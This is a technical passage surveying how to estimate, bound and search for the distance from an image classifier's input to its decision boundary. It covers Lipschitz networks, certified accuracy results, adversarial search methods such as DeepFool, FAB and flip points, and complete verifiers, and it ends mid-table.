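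$$d(x) \ge \min\{t(x)/\rho,\; \sigma\}.$$

But the proved limit on $\sigma$ depends on the smallest gradient and the largest Hessian near the whole boundary. Brau and colleagues could not compute these for their networks, so they estimated the radius from data. For a random 60% of the test images, they compared $t(x)$ with the distance found by a slow attack, and took the smallest distance at which the ratio exceeded $\rho$ as their estimate. The table gives this estimate for $\rho^*$ and the average distances, all computed with a separate search for each rival class.

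| Dataset and network | Distance found by attack | Distance along the gradient | Estimated radius $\hat\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.33 | 1.65 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| German traffic signs, MicronNet | 2.62 | 3.67 | 0.58 |

On average, the path along the gradient was between 1.2 and 2.2 times as long as the change the attack made. The estimate was much more accurate for images close to the boundary, as the theorem predicts. The estimated radius within which the error bound holds was less than half the average distance to the boundary on MNIST and about a quarter or less on the other datasets, so the bound covers mainly the images closest to the boundary.

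If the attack missed a shorter change, the measured ratio is too small and the estimated radius may be too large. Brau and colleagues tested the radius by running four attacks limited to changes of size $t(x)/\rho^*$. If the error bound held, none could succeed on an image within $\hat\sigma$ of the boundary. No attack succeeded on MNIST or the traffic signs, but the paper's text reports one success on Fashion-MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. The theorem remains valid, but these cases show that $\hat\sigma$ was too large for those two networks, so a lower bound based on an estimated radius is also an estimate.

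### 1-Lipschitz networks

It is also possible to build a network whose steepest slope is known before training starts. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the vector of logits never moves farther than the input does. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, Tsuzuku and colleagues' $l_2$ guarantee becomes

$$d(x) \ge \min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x)}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The guarantee takes a single prediction and needs no gradient. For a general $l_p$ norm, $\sqrt2$ becomes $2^{1/q}$, which is 2 for $l_\infty$.

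The formula also shows when the first-order estimate is safe in such a network. The gradient norm $a$ of the margin is at most $\sqrt2$ everywhere, so the estimate $g/a$ is at least the guarantee $g/\sqrt2$. If $a$ equals $\sqrt2$ at the input, the estimate equals the guarantee and cannot overestimate the distance to the boundary with that rival. It may still underestimate it, because the margin may flatten on the way to the boundary.

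The bound on the whole network is again a product of layer norms, but it need not be loose. Most such networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the layers cannot have different worst cases. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey of these networks, describe three ways to obtain them:

- A penalty during training pushes each matrix towards orthogonality. It is simple, but the result is only approximately orthogonal.
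- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. With two units, for example, the parameter can be an angle and the matrix a rotation by that angle. Training can change the angle freely, and the matrix always remains a rotation.
- The training algorithm itself moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

The activation function also affects how tight the guarantee is. ReLU removes the part of a change that falls on inactive units, so slopes shrink from layer to layer and the guarantee becomes loose. Sorting the units' values in small groups avoids this shrinkage because it only rearranges them, and taking absolute values also preserves the size of the slopes. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to the survey, no one has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for convolutional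 networks.

A known slope bound also removes a weakness of training on the first-order estimate, which a network can raise by flattening the margin only at the training images. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the slope limit holds everywhere, so a larger margin always means a larger guaranteed distance. Training can therefore use a hinge loss on the margin itself,

$$\max\left(0,\; \sqrt2\,\epsilon - \min_{j\neq y} g_j(x)\right),$$

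which is zero once the network classifies the image correctly with a guarantee of at least $\epsilon$. The survey illustrates the difference with one CIFAR-10 image. In a conventional network, its margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network guaranteed 0.24 for the same image.

### Unitary-gradient networks

A slope of at most 1 gives a lower bound, while a slope of exactly 1 gives the distance itself. Take two classes and a single margin function $g$ whose gradient has $l_2$ norm 1 everywhere between the input and the boundary. Because the slope is never more than 1, $d(x) \ge g(x)$. Now move from $x$ against the gradient at unit speed, adjusting the direction as the gradient turns. The margin falls by exactly 1 per unit of path, so the path reaches the boundary after a length of $g(x)$, and $d(x) \le g(x)$. The two inequalities together give

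$$d(x) = g(x).$$

The first-order estimate is $g(x)/1$, so it is exact too, even if the boundary is curved. For example, the distance from a point to a circle has gradient norm 1 everywhere except at the centre. The gradient's direction varies, but the straight line along it always leads to the nearest point of the circle.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, call a model with this property a signed distance classifier. Its output is the distance to the boundary instead of a probability. They designed an architecture, the unitary-gradient network, to meet the theoretical requirements, and report that it approximates a signed distance classifier in experiments. An approximation can overestimate or underestimate the distance, so a guarantee still needs a proof that the slope never exceeds 1. Even with that proof,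 the output may be smaller than the true distance if the slope falls below 1 somewhere.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change to the image within a given radius alters the prediction. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. The networks use orthogonal matrices, absolute values and shifts that move part of the data to neighbouring image positions. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves lengths only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

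The table compares the results that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt and for networks with block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers, a 2025 design. Radii are in the $l_2$ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. "Extra images" means training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Unaltered images | Radius 0.14 (36/255) | Radius 0.28 (72/255) | Radius 0.42 (108/255) |
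|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRO, 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, extra images | BRO, 2025 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, extra images | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, extra images | BRO, 2025 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, extra images | LipNeXt, 2026 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
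| ImageNet, extra images | BRO, 2025 | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

These guarantees are large enough to be useful. The best LipNeXt network in the table has a certified accuracy of 68.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.28, while Paiton and colleagues' conventional network had an accuracy of at most 1.91% at the smaller radius of 0.25. Larger radii remain difficult on ImageNet, where a LipNeXt network trained for radius 1 had a certified accuracy of 22.4% and classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly.

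Most of the gain from LipNeXt appears on unaltered images and at the smallest radius. On CIFAR-10 with extra images, it is 5.5 points ahead of the BRO network on unaltered images but only 1.3 points ahead at radius 0.42. LipNeXt also has 512 million parameters to BRO's 68 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. A 2022 design certified 49.0% at radius 0.42 without extra images, more than either newer network, but classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

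All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a formal check that found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. The survey also notes that LipNeXt trains at reduced numerical precision, so whether its slope bound holds depends on rounding during both training and certification. LipNeXt limits the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. A strict guarantee for the finished network would also need a proven upper limit on the remaining error.

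## Searching for the nearest boundary point

Judging a linear estimate requires the exact boundary distance or a good upper bound on it. Most searches for nearby boundary points give only upper bounds, and finding the exact distance usually takes far more computation.

### Line search along the gradient

The search that takes the least computation keeps the direction of the first-order step and measures the distance to the boundary in that direction. For the margin $g(t)=4-(1+t)^2$, the linear step from 0 ends at 1.5, where the margin is $-2.25$. The margin is positive at 0, so it must cross zero between these points. Bisection evaluates the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends have different signs. Here the midpoints are 0.75, 1.125, 0.9375 and so on, converging to the true distance, 1. Ten evaluations narrow the interval to about 0.0015. The upper end of the interval is the safe value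 to report because the decision has changed there.

If the linear step falls short of the boundary, the search has to go further before it can bisect. For the margin $e^{-t}-e^{-3}$, the estimated distance is 0.95, where the margin is still positive. Doubling the step gives 1.9, where the margin is also positive, and then 3.8, where it is negative. Bisection between 1.9 and 3.8 then finds the boundary at 3.

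Bisection finds a crossing, but not always the first one. Suppose the margin along the line is negative between 0.4 and 0.6 and again beyond 1. Bisection on the interval from 0 to 1.5 first tests 0.75, finds a positive margin and discards the half that contains the nearer crossings. It then converges to 1, which is a valid upper bound but 2.5 times the distance to the first crossing.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds every crossing of the decision boundary on a line segment when the network is piecewise linear. The input to each first-layer unit changes linearly along the segment, so a unit that receives $q$ at one end and $r$ at the other, with opposite signs, switches at the fraction $q/(q-r)$ of the way. The algorithm sorts these switching points to divide the segment into pieces on which the first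 layer is linear, then divides the pieces again for each later layer. The margin is linear on each final piece, so its values at the two ends determine where it is zero.

With $l$ layers of $m$ ReLU units, the number of pieces can grow like $m^l$. In practice, most units don't change between active and inactive along a given segment, and ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line of inputs where the advice was otherwise "weak left", they found a stretch of "strong left" that a plot of sampled points had missed.

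The distance to the first boundary crossing along a line from the input, even when computed exactly, is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary point. For the gradient direction, Brau and colleagues' error theorem limits how far this distance can exceed the true minimum, but only for inputs close enough to the boundary.

### Keeping pixels within their limits

A straight line against the gradient can leave the set of valid images before it reaches the boundary. Cutting off each pixel at 0 or 1 afterwards repairs the image, but the shortened change may no longer reach the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore include the limits in the linearised problem. With $w = \nabla g_j(x)$, they solve

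$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w,\delta\rangle \le -g_j(x), \qquad 0 \le x_i+\delta_i \le 1,$$

for each rival class $j$ and keep the shortest solution.

In the $l_2$ norm, the solution moves each pixel by $-\lambda w_i$, or to its limit if that comes first. The only unknown is $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the linearised margin falls at a constant rate that decreases each time a pixel reaches its limit. The algorithm sorts the pixels by the value of $\lambda$ at which they reach their limits, finds the interval between consecutive values in which the margin reaches zero, and solves one linear equation for $\lambda$ in that interval. Sorting $d$ numbers takes time of order $d\log d$, and the remaining steps take time proportional to $d$.

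For example, take slopes $(3,4)$, a margin of 2 and pixel values $(0.9, 0.2)$. The unconstrained $l_2$ change is $(-0.24,-0.32)$, which would make the second pixel negative. Clipping that pixel to zero gives the change $(-0.24,-0.2)$, which lowers the margin by only 1.52. In the constrained solution, the second pixel still moves by $-0.2$, which lowers the margin by 0.8, so the first pixel must move by $-0.4$ to lower it by the remaining 1.2. This change has length 0.447, compared with 0.4 for the unconstrained change.

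The other two norms also require one sorting step. For $l_1$, the algorithm moves the pixel with the steepest slope to its limit, then the next steepest, until the margin reaches zero. For $l_\infty$, all pixels move by the same amount, except that each stops if it reaches its limit. If the margin is still positive when every pixel has reached its limit, the linearised problem has no solution. In the example, this happens for any margin above $3\times0.9+4\times0.2=3.5$.

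For a nonlinear classifier, a step that reduces the linearised margin to zero may not change the decision. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore replace $g_j(x)$ in the constraint with a variable target and use binary search to find the target whose solution lies on the real boundary. For the curved margin above, the linear step is calculated for a fall of 3 and overshoots. A target of 2 gives a step of $2/2=1$, which ends exactly on the boundary. With pixel limits, the search follows a path that bends each time a pixel reaches 0 or 1. The whole path is calculated from the gradient at the original image, so it doesn't account for changes in the slopes along the way.

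### Repeated linear steps

DeepFool recomputes the gradient after every step and stops as soon as the decision changes. On $e^{-t}-e^{-3}$ its successive positions are 0.95, 1.82, 2.51, 2.90 and 2.99, which approach the boundary at 3 but never cross it. To cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02. On $4-(1+t)^2$ the first step overshoots the boundary at 1, so DeepFool stops at 1.5 and returns 1.53 after the multiplication.

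On a 2015 laptop, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image for a small convolutional MNIST network, while Szegedy and colleagues' method took more than four seconds. DeepFool's changes were also about 20% shorter. But each step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point rather than the one nearest to the original image, and the method doesn't shorten the change after the decision flips.

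Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed FAB to fix both problems. At the current point $x^{(i)}$, it linearises the margins and chooses the rival whose linearised boundary is nearest. It then projects both $x^{(i)}$ and the original image $x$ onto that boundary, using Hein and Andriushchenko's algorithm to respect the pixel limits. Writing $P$ for this projection, the next point is the weighted average

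$$x^{(i+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x^{(i)}) + \alpha\,P(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\left\{\frac{a}{a+b},\; \alpha_{\max}\right\},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the distances that $x^{(i)}$ and $x$ move in the projection. A larger $\alpha$ pulls the search towards the original image. When $x^{(i)}$ is already close to the boundary, $a$ and therefore $\alpha$ are small, and the search stays near the point where the linear approximation is most reliable. FAB can also extend both projections slightly to help the search cross the boundary.

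Whenever the decision changes, FAB records the point if it is the closest so far, then moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues. On $4-(1+t)^2$, without the extension, it records 1.5, steps back to 1.35 and linearises again. The next two points it records are 1.026 and 1.0015. After the last iteration, FAB takes three interpolation steps between the best point and the original image to reduce the distance further.

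FAB can also restart from random points around the image, at a distance of half the length of the best change so far. The earlier margin $1-0.1u-v^2$ shows why this helps. At the origin, the gradient points only along $u$, so both DeepFool and FAB find the boundary at distance 10. If FAB then restarts at $(3,4)$, which is 5 from the origin, the gradient there points almost entirely along $v$, and projecting the origin onto the new linearised boundary gives a point only 2.1 away. Later steps can then approach the true distance of just under 1.

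Multiplying all logits by a constant changes neither the first-order estimate nor FAB's result, so large logits don't weaken FAB the way they can weaken attacks on the cross-entropy loss.

### Matyasko and Chau's primal-dual attack

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the length of the change to the input plus a penalty for leaving the decision unchanged. If the penalty's weight is too small, the decision doesn't change, and if it is too large, the change is longer than necessary. The attack therefore finds a good weight by binary search, running a complete optimisation for each value it tries.

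Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, adjust the weight and the change together in a single run. They describe this as a game between two players. One player chooses the change $\delta$ to minimise

$$\lambda_1\|\delta\| + \lambda_2 \log\bigl(1+e^{m(x+\delta)}\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest rival score. The other player raises $\lambda_2$ while the network still classifies the image correctly and lowers it once the decision has changed. The search therefore moves back and forth across the boundary, and the algorithm keeps the shortest successful change. The second player uses the actual decision, which has no useful gradient, while the first uses the smooth logarithmic loss. Because the two optimise different functions, the theory promises only a weak form of equilibrium and not the shortest change.

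The $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms have corners, where ordinary gradient steps converge slowly. Matyasko and Chau therefore take a gradient step on the loss alone and then apply a proximal operator, which finds a change to the input that has a smaller norm but stays close to the current one. The $l_1$ operator shrinks every entry and sets small ones to zero, so a shrinkage of 0.2 turns the change $(0.5, 0.1)$ into $(0.3, 0)$. The $l_\infty$ operator reduces only the largest entries and gives $(0.3, 0.1)$ for the same change and shrinkage.

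The comparison of attacks used the first 1,000 images of each dataset. The table gives the average $l_2$ length of successful changes to correctly classified images. FAB and the primal-dual attack used 100 restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but 10 restarts on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FAB | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
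| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, adversarial ($l_\infty$) | 5.03 | 2.08 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, adversarial ($l_2$) | 3.08 | 2.34 | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.272 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial ($l_\infty$) | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.695 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial ($l_2$) | 0.906 | 0.712 | 0.698 | 0.682 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
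| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial ($l_\infty$) | 3.43 | 2.34 | 2.35 | 2.10 |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial ($l_2$) | 4.53 | 3.65 | 3.67 | 3.54 |

The primal-dual attack found the shortest changes in every row, though its lead over FAB is small on MNIST and CIFAR-10. How much longer DeepFool's changes are depends heavily on the network. Its average distance is 15% above the primal-dual result on the ordinary MNIST network, but nearly five times as large on the one trained against $l_\infty$ attacks. DeepFool's results therefore suggest that this training makes the $l_2$ distance 4.5 times as large, while the primal-dual results show almost no increase.

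The differences can be larger in other norms. On the same $l_\infty$-trained MNIST network, FAB's average $l_1$ change was 3.48 and the primal-dual attack's was 2.32. Matyasko and Chau also compared accuracy under attack, averaged over several radii and networks. Their method left the lowest accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and norm. In the remaining one, the $l_\infty$ norm on Restricted ImageNet, PGD left slightly lower accuracy.

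For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, DeepFool took 13 seconds on one graphics processor, Carlini–Wagner took about four hours, and FAB took nearly six. The $l_2$ version of the primal-dual attack took just under three hours with 100 restarts and 19 minutes with 10. The average CIFAR-10 changes were at most about 1% longer with 10 restarts than with 100. All the lengths in the table are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest boundary point.

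### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary treat the same task as a standard problem in constrained optimisation. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019), they define a flip point as any input on the boundary between two output classes. To find the closest one between classes $c$ and $j$, they solve

$$\min_{\hat x}\|\hat x-x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_c(\hat x)=z_j(\hat x), \qquad z_c(\hat x) \ge z_k(\hat x) \text{ for every other class } k,$$

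where the $z$ are softmax outputs. The inequality excludes ties between lower-scoring classes. Extra constraints can keep pixels within their limits or restrict a feature to whole numbers.

The equality constraint makes the problem well defined because the boundary has a closest point. There is generally no closest input with a different decision, since inputs just across the boundary can lie arbitrarily close to it.

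They solve the problem with three optimisation packages, NLopt, IPOPT and MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox, and with a homotopy method of their own. The homotopy method first changes the constant terms in the network's last layer so that the original input is a flip point. It also rescales the activation functions to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding. It then returns the network to its original form in up to ten stages, starting each search from the previous flip point. For example, subtracting 3 from the margin $4-(1+t)^2$ puts the boundary at $t=0$. Restoring the 3 in three equal stages moves the flip point to 0.41, 0.73 and then 1.

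Finding a flip point took less than a second per image on a 2017 laptop, but the networks were small and used compressed images. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that the algorithms almost always converged to the same point on a 12-layer network that separates ships from planes using 200 numbers per image. For fewer than 5% of images, interior-point algorithms, which approach the constraints from inside, found closer flip points. In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, Yousefzadeh (2020) also cites the variety of algorithms as a reason to be confident that the search usually finds the closest flip point.

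Agreement between solvers is useful evidence that they have found the closest point, because different algorithms take different steps and would often stop at different points if there were many local minima. But it is not proof. The solvers use the same gradients and often the same starting point, so they can all miss the same part of the boundary. On the earlier margin $1-0.1u-2\max(0,\,v-0.1)$, every solver that follows the gradient from the origin goes to $(10,0)$, the closest boundary point in its neighbourhood. They would all return a distance of 10, although the boundary is only about 0.6 away. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding the closest point, because the problem is not convex.

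A comparison with a fixed-radius attack shows that the form of the search also affects how close a boundary point it finds. For one image, minimising the loss within an $l_2$ radius of 0.5 produced an adversarial example at distance 0.494, while the closest flip point found was at 0.178. The attack's objective did not favour changes smaller than the limit. A line search from the adversarial example back towards the image found a much closer boundary point without further optimisation.

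Yousefzadeh's method can also vary only selected features. With one continuous feature, the problem reduces to a line search by bisection or a similar method. The resulting distance is an upper bound on the distance with all features free, since letting more features vary cannot increase the minimum distance.

### Complete methods

Exact methods for ReLU networks have to account for every part of the boundary that could be closer than the nearest point found so far. Croce and Hein write that finding the minimal change is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, citing Katz and colleagues' 2017 work on the verifier Reluplex. This is a worst-case result, as is Weng and colleagues' limit on approximating the distance.

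The difficulty comes from the number of on–off patterns. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the margin is linear and the $l_\infty$ problem is a linear program, which is easy to solve. The two-unit network from the discussion of deep networks,

$$g(u,v)=3.5-\max(0,\,0.5+u+0.5v)-\max(0,\,0.5+u-0.5v),$$

has four patterns:

| First unit | Second unit | Margin | $l_\infty$ distance to the boundary in this region |
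|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | $2.5-2u$ | 1.25 |
| On | Off | $3-u-0.5v$ | 3.5 |
| Off | On | $3-u+0.5v$ | 3.5 |
| Off | Off | $3.5$ | no boundary |

The smallest value, 1.25, is the exact distance. Thirty uncertain units could produce about a billion patterns, so practical methods have to rule out large groups of them at once.

Mixed-integer programming, which Croce and Hein credit to Tjeng and colleagues in this setting, gives the whole problem to a general solver. Suppose a unit receives $z$, which lies between $l<0$ and $r>0$, and outputs $y$. A standard encoding adds a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1 and requires

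$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le rs, \qquad y \le z-l(1-s).$$

These conditions force $y=z$ when $s=1$ and $y=0$ when $s=0$. The solver then minimises the norm of the input change, subject to the margin being zero or negative.

To avoid checking every pattern, the solver first lets $s$ take any value between 0 and 1. The conditions then give the upper line that Fast-Lin uses, $y \le r(z-l)/(r-l)$, so the relaxed problem gives a lower bound on the distance. If the bound is too weak, the solver splits the problem into one case with $s=0$ and another with $s=1$, and repeats this for other units. It can discard a case once the lower bound for that case exceeds the length of a successful change already found. When no cases remain, the length of the shortest successful change found is the minimum distance, up to numerical precision. If time runs out first, the solver still has a lower bound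 and, if it has found a successful change, an upper bound.

GeoCert, the algorithm in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), works outwards from the input through the network's linear regions. It keeps a list of region faces ordered by distance from the input and repeatedly removes the closest. If that face is part of the decision boundary, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it enters the region on the other side and adds that region's faces to the list.

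In the two-unit network, the input's region has two faces at distance 1/3, each where one unit switches off, and a piece of the decision boundary at 1.25. GeoCert crosses both switching faces, which adds two faces at distance 0.5 and two pieces of decision boundary at 3.5 to the search. The faces at 0.5 lead to the region where both units are off, which contains no decision boundary. The closest remaining face is the piece of boundary at 1.25, so the search ends with that as the exact distance.

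Because the algorithm removes faces in this order, it cannot miss a closer boundary point. A straight line from the input to such a point would cross only faces that are at least as close as the point, so the algorithm would have removed those faces first and reached the point. For the same reason, the distance to the closest face on the list is a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the boundary at every stage, even if the user stops early. The first such bound is the radius of the largest ball centered on the input that fits inside its linear region. The search can also be restricted to valid images by cutting each region off at the pixel limits. The running time depends on how many regions lie closer than the boundary, and a large network can have an enormous number of them.

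### Yes-or-no queries

Many verifiers answer a narrower question: does any change within a given radius alter the decision? Repeating this question at different radii brackets the distance, as Carlini and colleagues did on MNIST. Suppose an attack on the two-unit network has found a change of size 1.6:

| Radius tested | Is there a change that alters the decision? | Interval for the distance |
|---|---|---|
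| 0.8 | No | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| 1.2 | No | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| 1.4 | Yes | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| 1.3 | Yes | 1.2 to 1.3 |

Every answer halves the interval, so 11 queries would narrow it to less than 0.001. Unlike bisection along a line, this procedure cannot skip a nearer crossing, because each query covers the whole ball. A "no" gives a guarantee and a "yes" gives an upper bound. If the verifier finds a change shorter than the tested radius, the interval can shrink by more than half. If a query runs out of time, the interval does not shrink, and the guarantee and upper bound may remain far apart.

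The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests tools on such questions. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the 2025 contest had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The limits for one benchmark can add up to at most six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. (VNN-COMP scheduled its next contest for July 2026.)

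α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It bounds the network by linear relaxation on a graphics processor and uses gradient ascent to choose lines that give tighter bounds. If the bound is still too weak to give an answer, it splits the problem into cases, for example by fixing a unit as on or off, and bounds each case separately. It can also add constraints to tighten the bounds, and for smaller networks it can switch to mixed-integer programming.

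The software supports convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as well as transformers. The team entered every benchmark, including ones based on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the VGG-16 architecture. The strongest verifiers can therefore handle much larger networks than the MNIST classifiers of 2017, at least at the benchmarks' radii. But the official scores don't measure the share of instances solved, because the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points even if it leaves many instances undecided. The contest also doesn't require tools to find boundary distances, which would take a series of queries for each image, including difficult ones close to the true distance.

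If tools disagree, the rules require the one that reports a violation to supply an input that breaks the property, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. A false claim that a property holds is harder to detect, because another tool has to find a counterexample. Rounding errors could cause such mistakes, and PyRAT's developers say its bounds account for floating-point arithmetic.

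## How the estimates and guarantees compare with boundary search

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared the first-order estimate with distances found by search. Other researchers compared guarantees with exact distances, on networks small enough for a complete verifier. These studies differ in norm, network and reference distance, all of which affect the tightness ratio.

### The flip-point comparison

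For *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. It has 12 hidden layers, which narrow from 700 units to 40, and two softmax outputs. The activation function is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, with a steepness learned for each layer. The network takes 200 wavelet coefficients as input instead of pixels. These coefficients describe patterns in the image at several scales. The network classifies 84.05% of test images correctly.

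For each image, they computed both Elsayed and colleagues' version of the first-order estimate and the $l_2$ distance to the closest flip point they could find. They also searched along the gradient direction for the point where the decision changes.

| Quantity | Divided by the distance to the closest flip point |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate, images closer than 0.01 to the boundary | about 0.5 |
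| First-order estimate, images farther away | down to 0.05 or less |
| Distance to the boundary along the gradient direction | 1.06 on average |

Two of the images discussed are 0.178 and 2.14 from their closest flip points, so the first row covers only images very near the boundary. For 7% of the data, a step in the gradient direction left the set of valid images before reaching the boundary, while none of the closest flip points broke the pixel limits.

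The estimate is far off mainly because the slope at the image poorly predicts the distance to the boundary. The direction of the gradient contributed little to the error, since it led to a part of the boundary almost as close as the closest one found. If the boundary in that direction is 20 times as far away as estimated, the margin's average slope on the way there is a twentieth of its slope at the image. The margin must therefore fall steeply at first and then flatten, as in the earlier example $e^{-t}-e^{-3}$, where the estimate was about a third of the true distance.

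Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also plot the angle between the gradient and the direction to the closest flip point. The angles were far from zero and tended to grow with the distance to the flip point. The smallest angle at a given distance rose roughly in proportion to that distance. They conclude that the gradient direction is unreliable.

A moderate angle, however, adds little to the measured distance. If the boundary were flat, a line at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest path would reach it after $1/\cos\theta$ times the shortest distance. This factor is 1.06 at 20 degrees, 1.15 at 30 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees. The angle matters more to someone who wants to know which features the smallest change would alter. The line search may do worse on other networks. In Brau and colleagues' experiments, the path along the gradient was 1.2 to 2.2 times as long as the change found by the attack.

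### What the flip-point study tested

The study tested neither of the 2017 methods. However, Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee never exceeds the first-order estimate, so where the estimate is a twentieth of the distance, the guarantee is at most a twentieth of it too. The guarantee would still be valid on this network, but very loose. Matyasko and Chau's training can change how accurate the linear approximation is, so a test on an ordinarily trained network is weak evidence about networks trained with their method.

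The paper states that the network's outputs are softmax probabilities, but not whether the estimate was computed from the probabilities or the logits. With two classes, the estimate from probabilities equals the logit estimate times $\sinh(g)/g$, which is always greater than 1. If the published estimates used probabilities, the logit estimates would have been even smaller. The estimate is therefore too small either way, though the size of the error would differ.

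The factor of 2 near the boundary is harder to explain, because the estimate for a smooth network should become accurate as the image approaches the boundary. The earlier curvature bounds allow the distance to be twice the estimate only if $Kg/a^2$ is at least $1/2$. For an image at distance 0.01 with an estimate of 0.005, $K/a$ must be at least 100, so the gradient could change by its entire length within a distance of 0.01. Steep activation functions might produce such a change.

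A mismatch in scale would also produce a factor of 2. With two classes, the amount by which one probability exceeds $1/2$ is half the difference between the two probabilities. Dividing this amount by the norm of the difference's gradient would give half the correct estimate. The paper doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to rule this out.

The solvers may have missed closer boundary points, so some estimates may be better than they appear. But this could fully explain a ratio of 0.05 only if the boundary were 20 times closer than the closest point found. A more serious limitation is that the study used a single small network with two classes and smooth activation functions, so its factors of 2 and 20 may not apply to other networks.

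### How far the linear approximation holds

*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far a linear approximation holds in different directions, using an MNIST network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. At each image, some directions of change strongly affect the last hidden layer, while others hardly affect it. The singular value decomposition of the Jacobian, the matrix of this layer's slopes, ranks the directions by sensitivity.

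The test measures how far the image can move along each direction before the linear prediction of the layer's output no longer matches the real output. The two match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.95, meaning the angle between them is at most about 18 degrees. After training, the linear prediction held about three times as far along the least sensitive directions as along the most sensitive ones.

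This is unfavourable for the first-order estimate, because the margin's gradient tends to point along sensitive directions, where the approximation fails soonest. However, cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two outputs, so a linear prediction with the right direction but the wrong length would pass the test and could still give a wrong distance.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the distance to the boundary in a given direction $v$:

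$$\frac{g-\delta}{\|J v\|_1}.$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the top two logits, $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits, and $\delta$ is a bound on the total error of the logits' linear approximation. The theorem assumes this bound, so a user who wants a guarantee would have to prove that it holds along the whole path. A guarantee for every direction would require a proven bound for each one.

### Guarantees against exact distances

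Weng and colleagues compared their guarantees with exact $l_\infty$ distances computed by the complete verifier Reluplex. They used MNIST networks with one or two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and averaged over 100 test images. The table shows each method's average divided by the average exact distance. "Full LP" solves a linear program for every unit and gives the tightest guarantee in the comparison. CLEVER gives an estimate, and the Carlini–Wagner attack gives an upper bound.

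| Hidden layers | Rival class | Exact distance | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Full LP | CLEVER | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runner-up | 0.041 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.06 |
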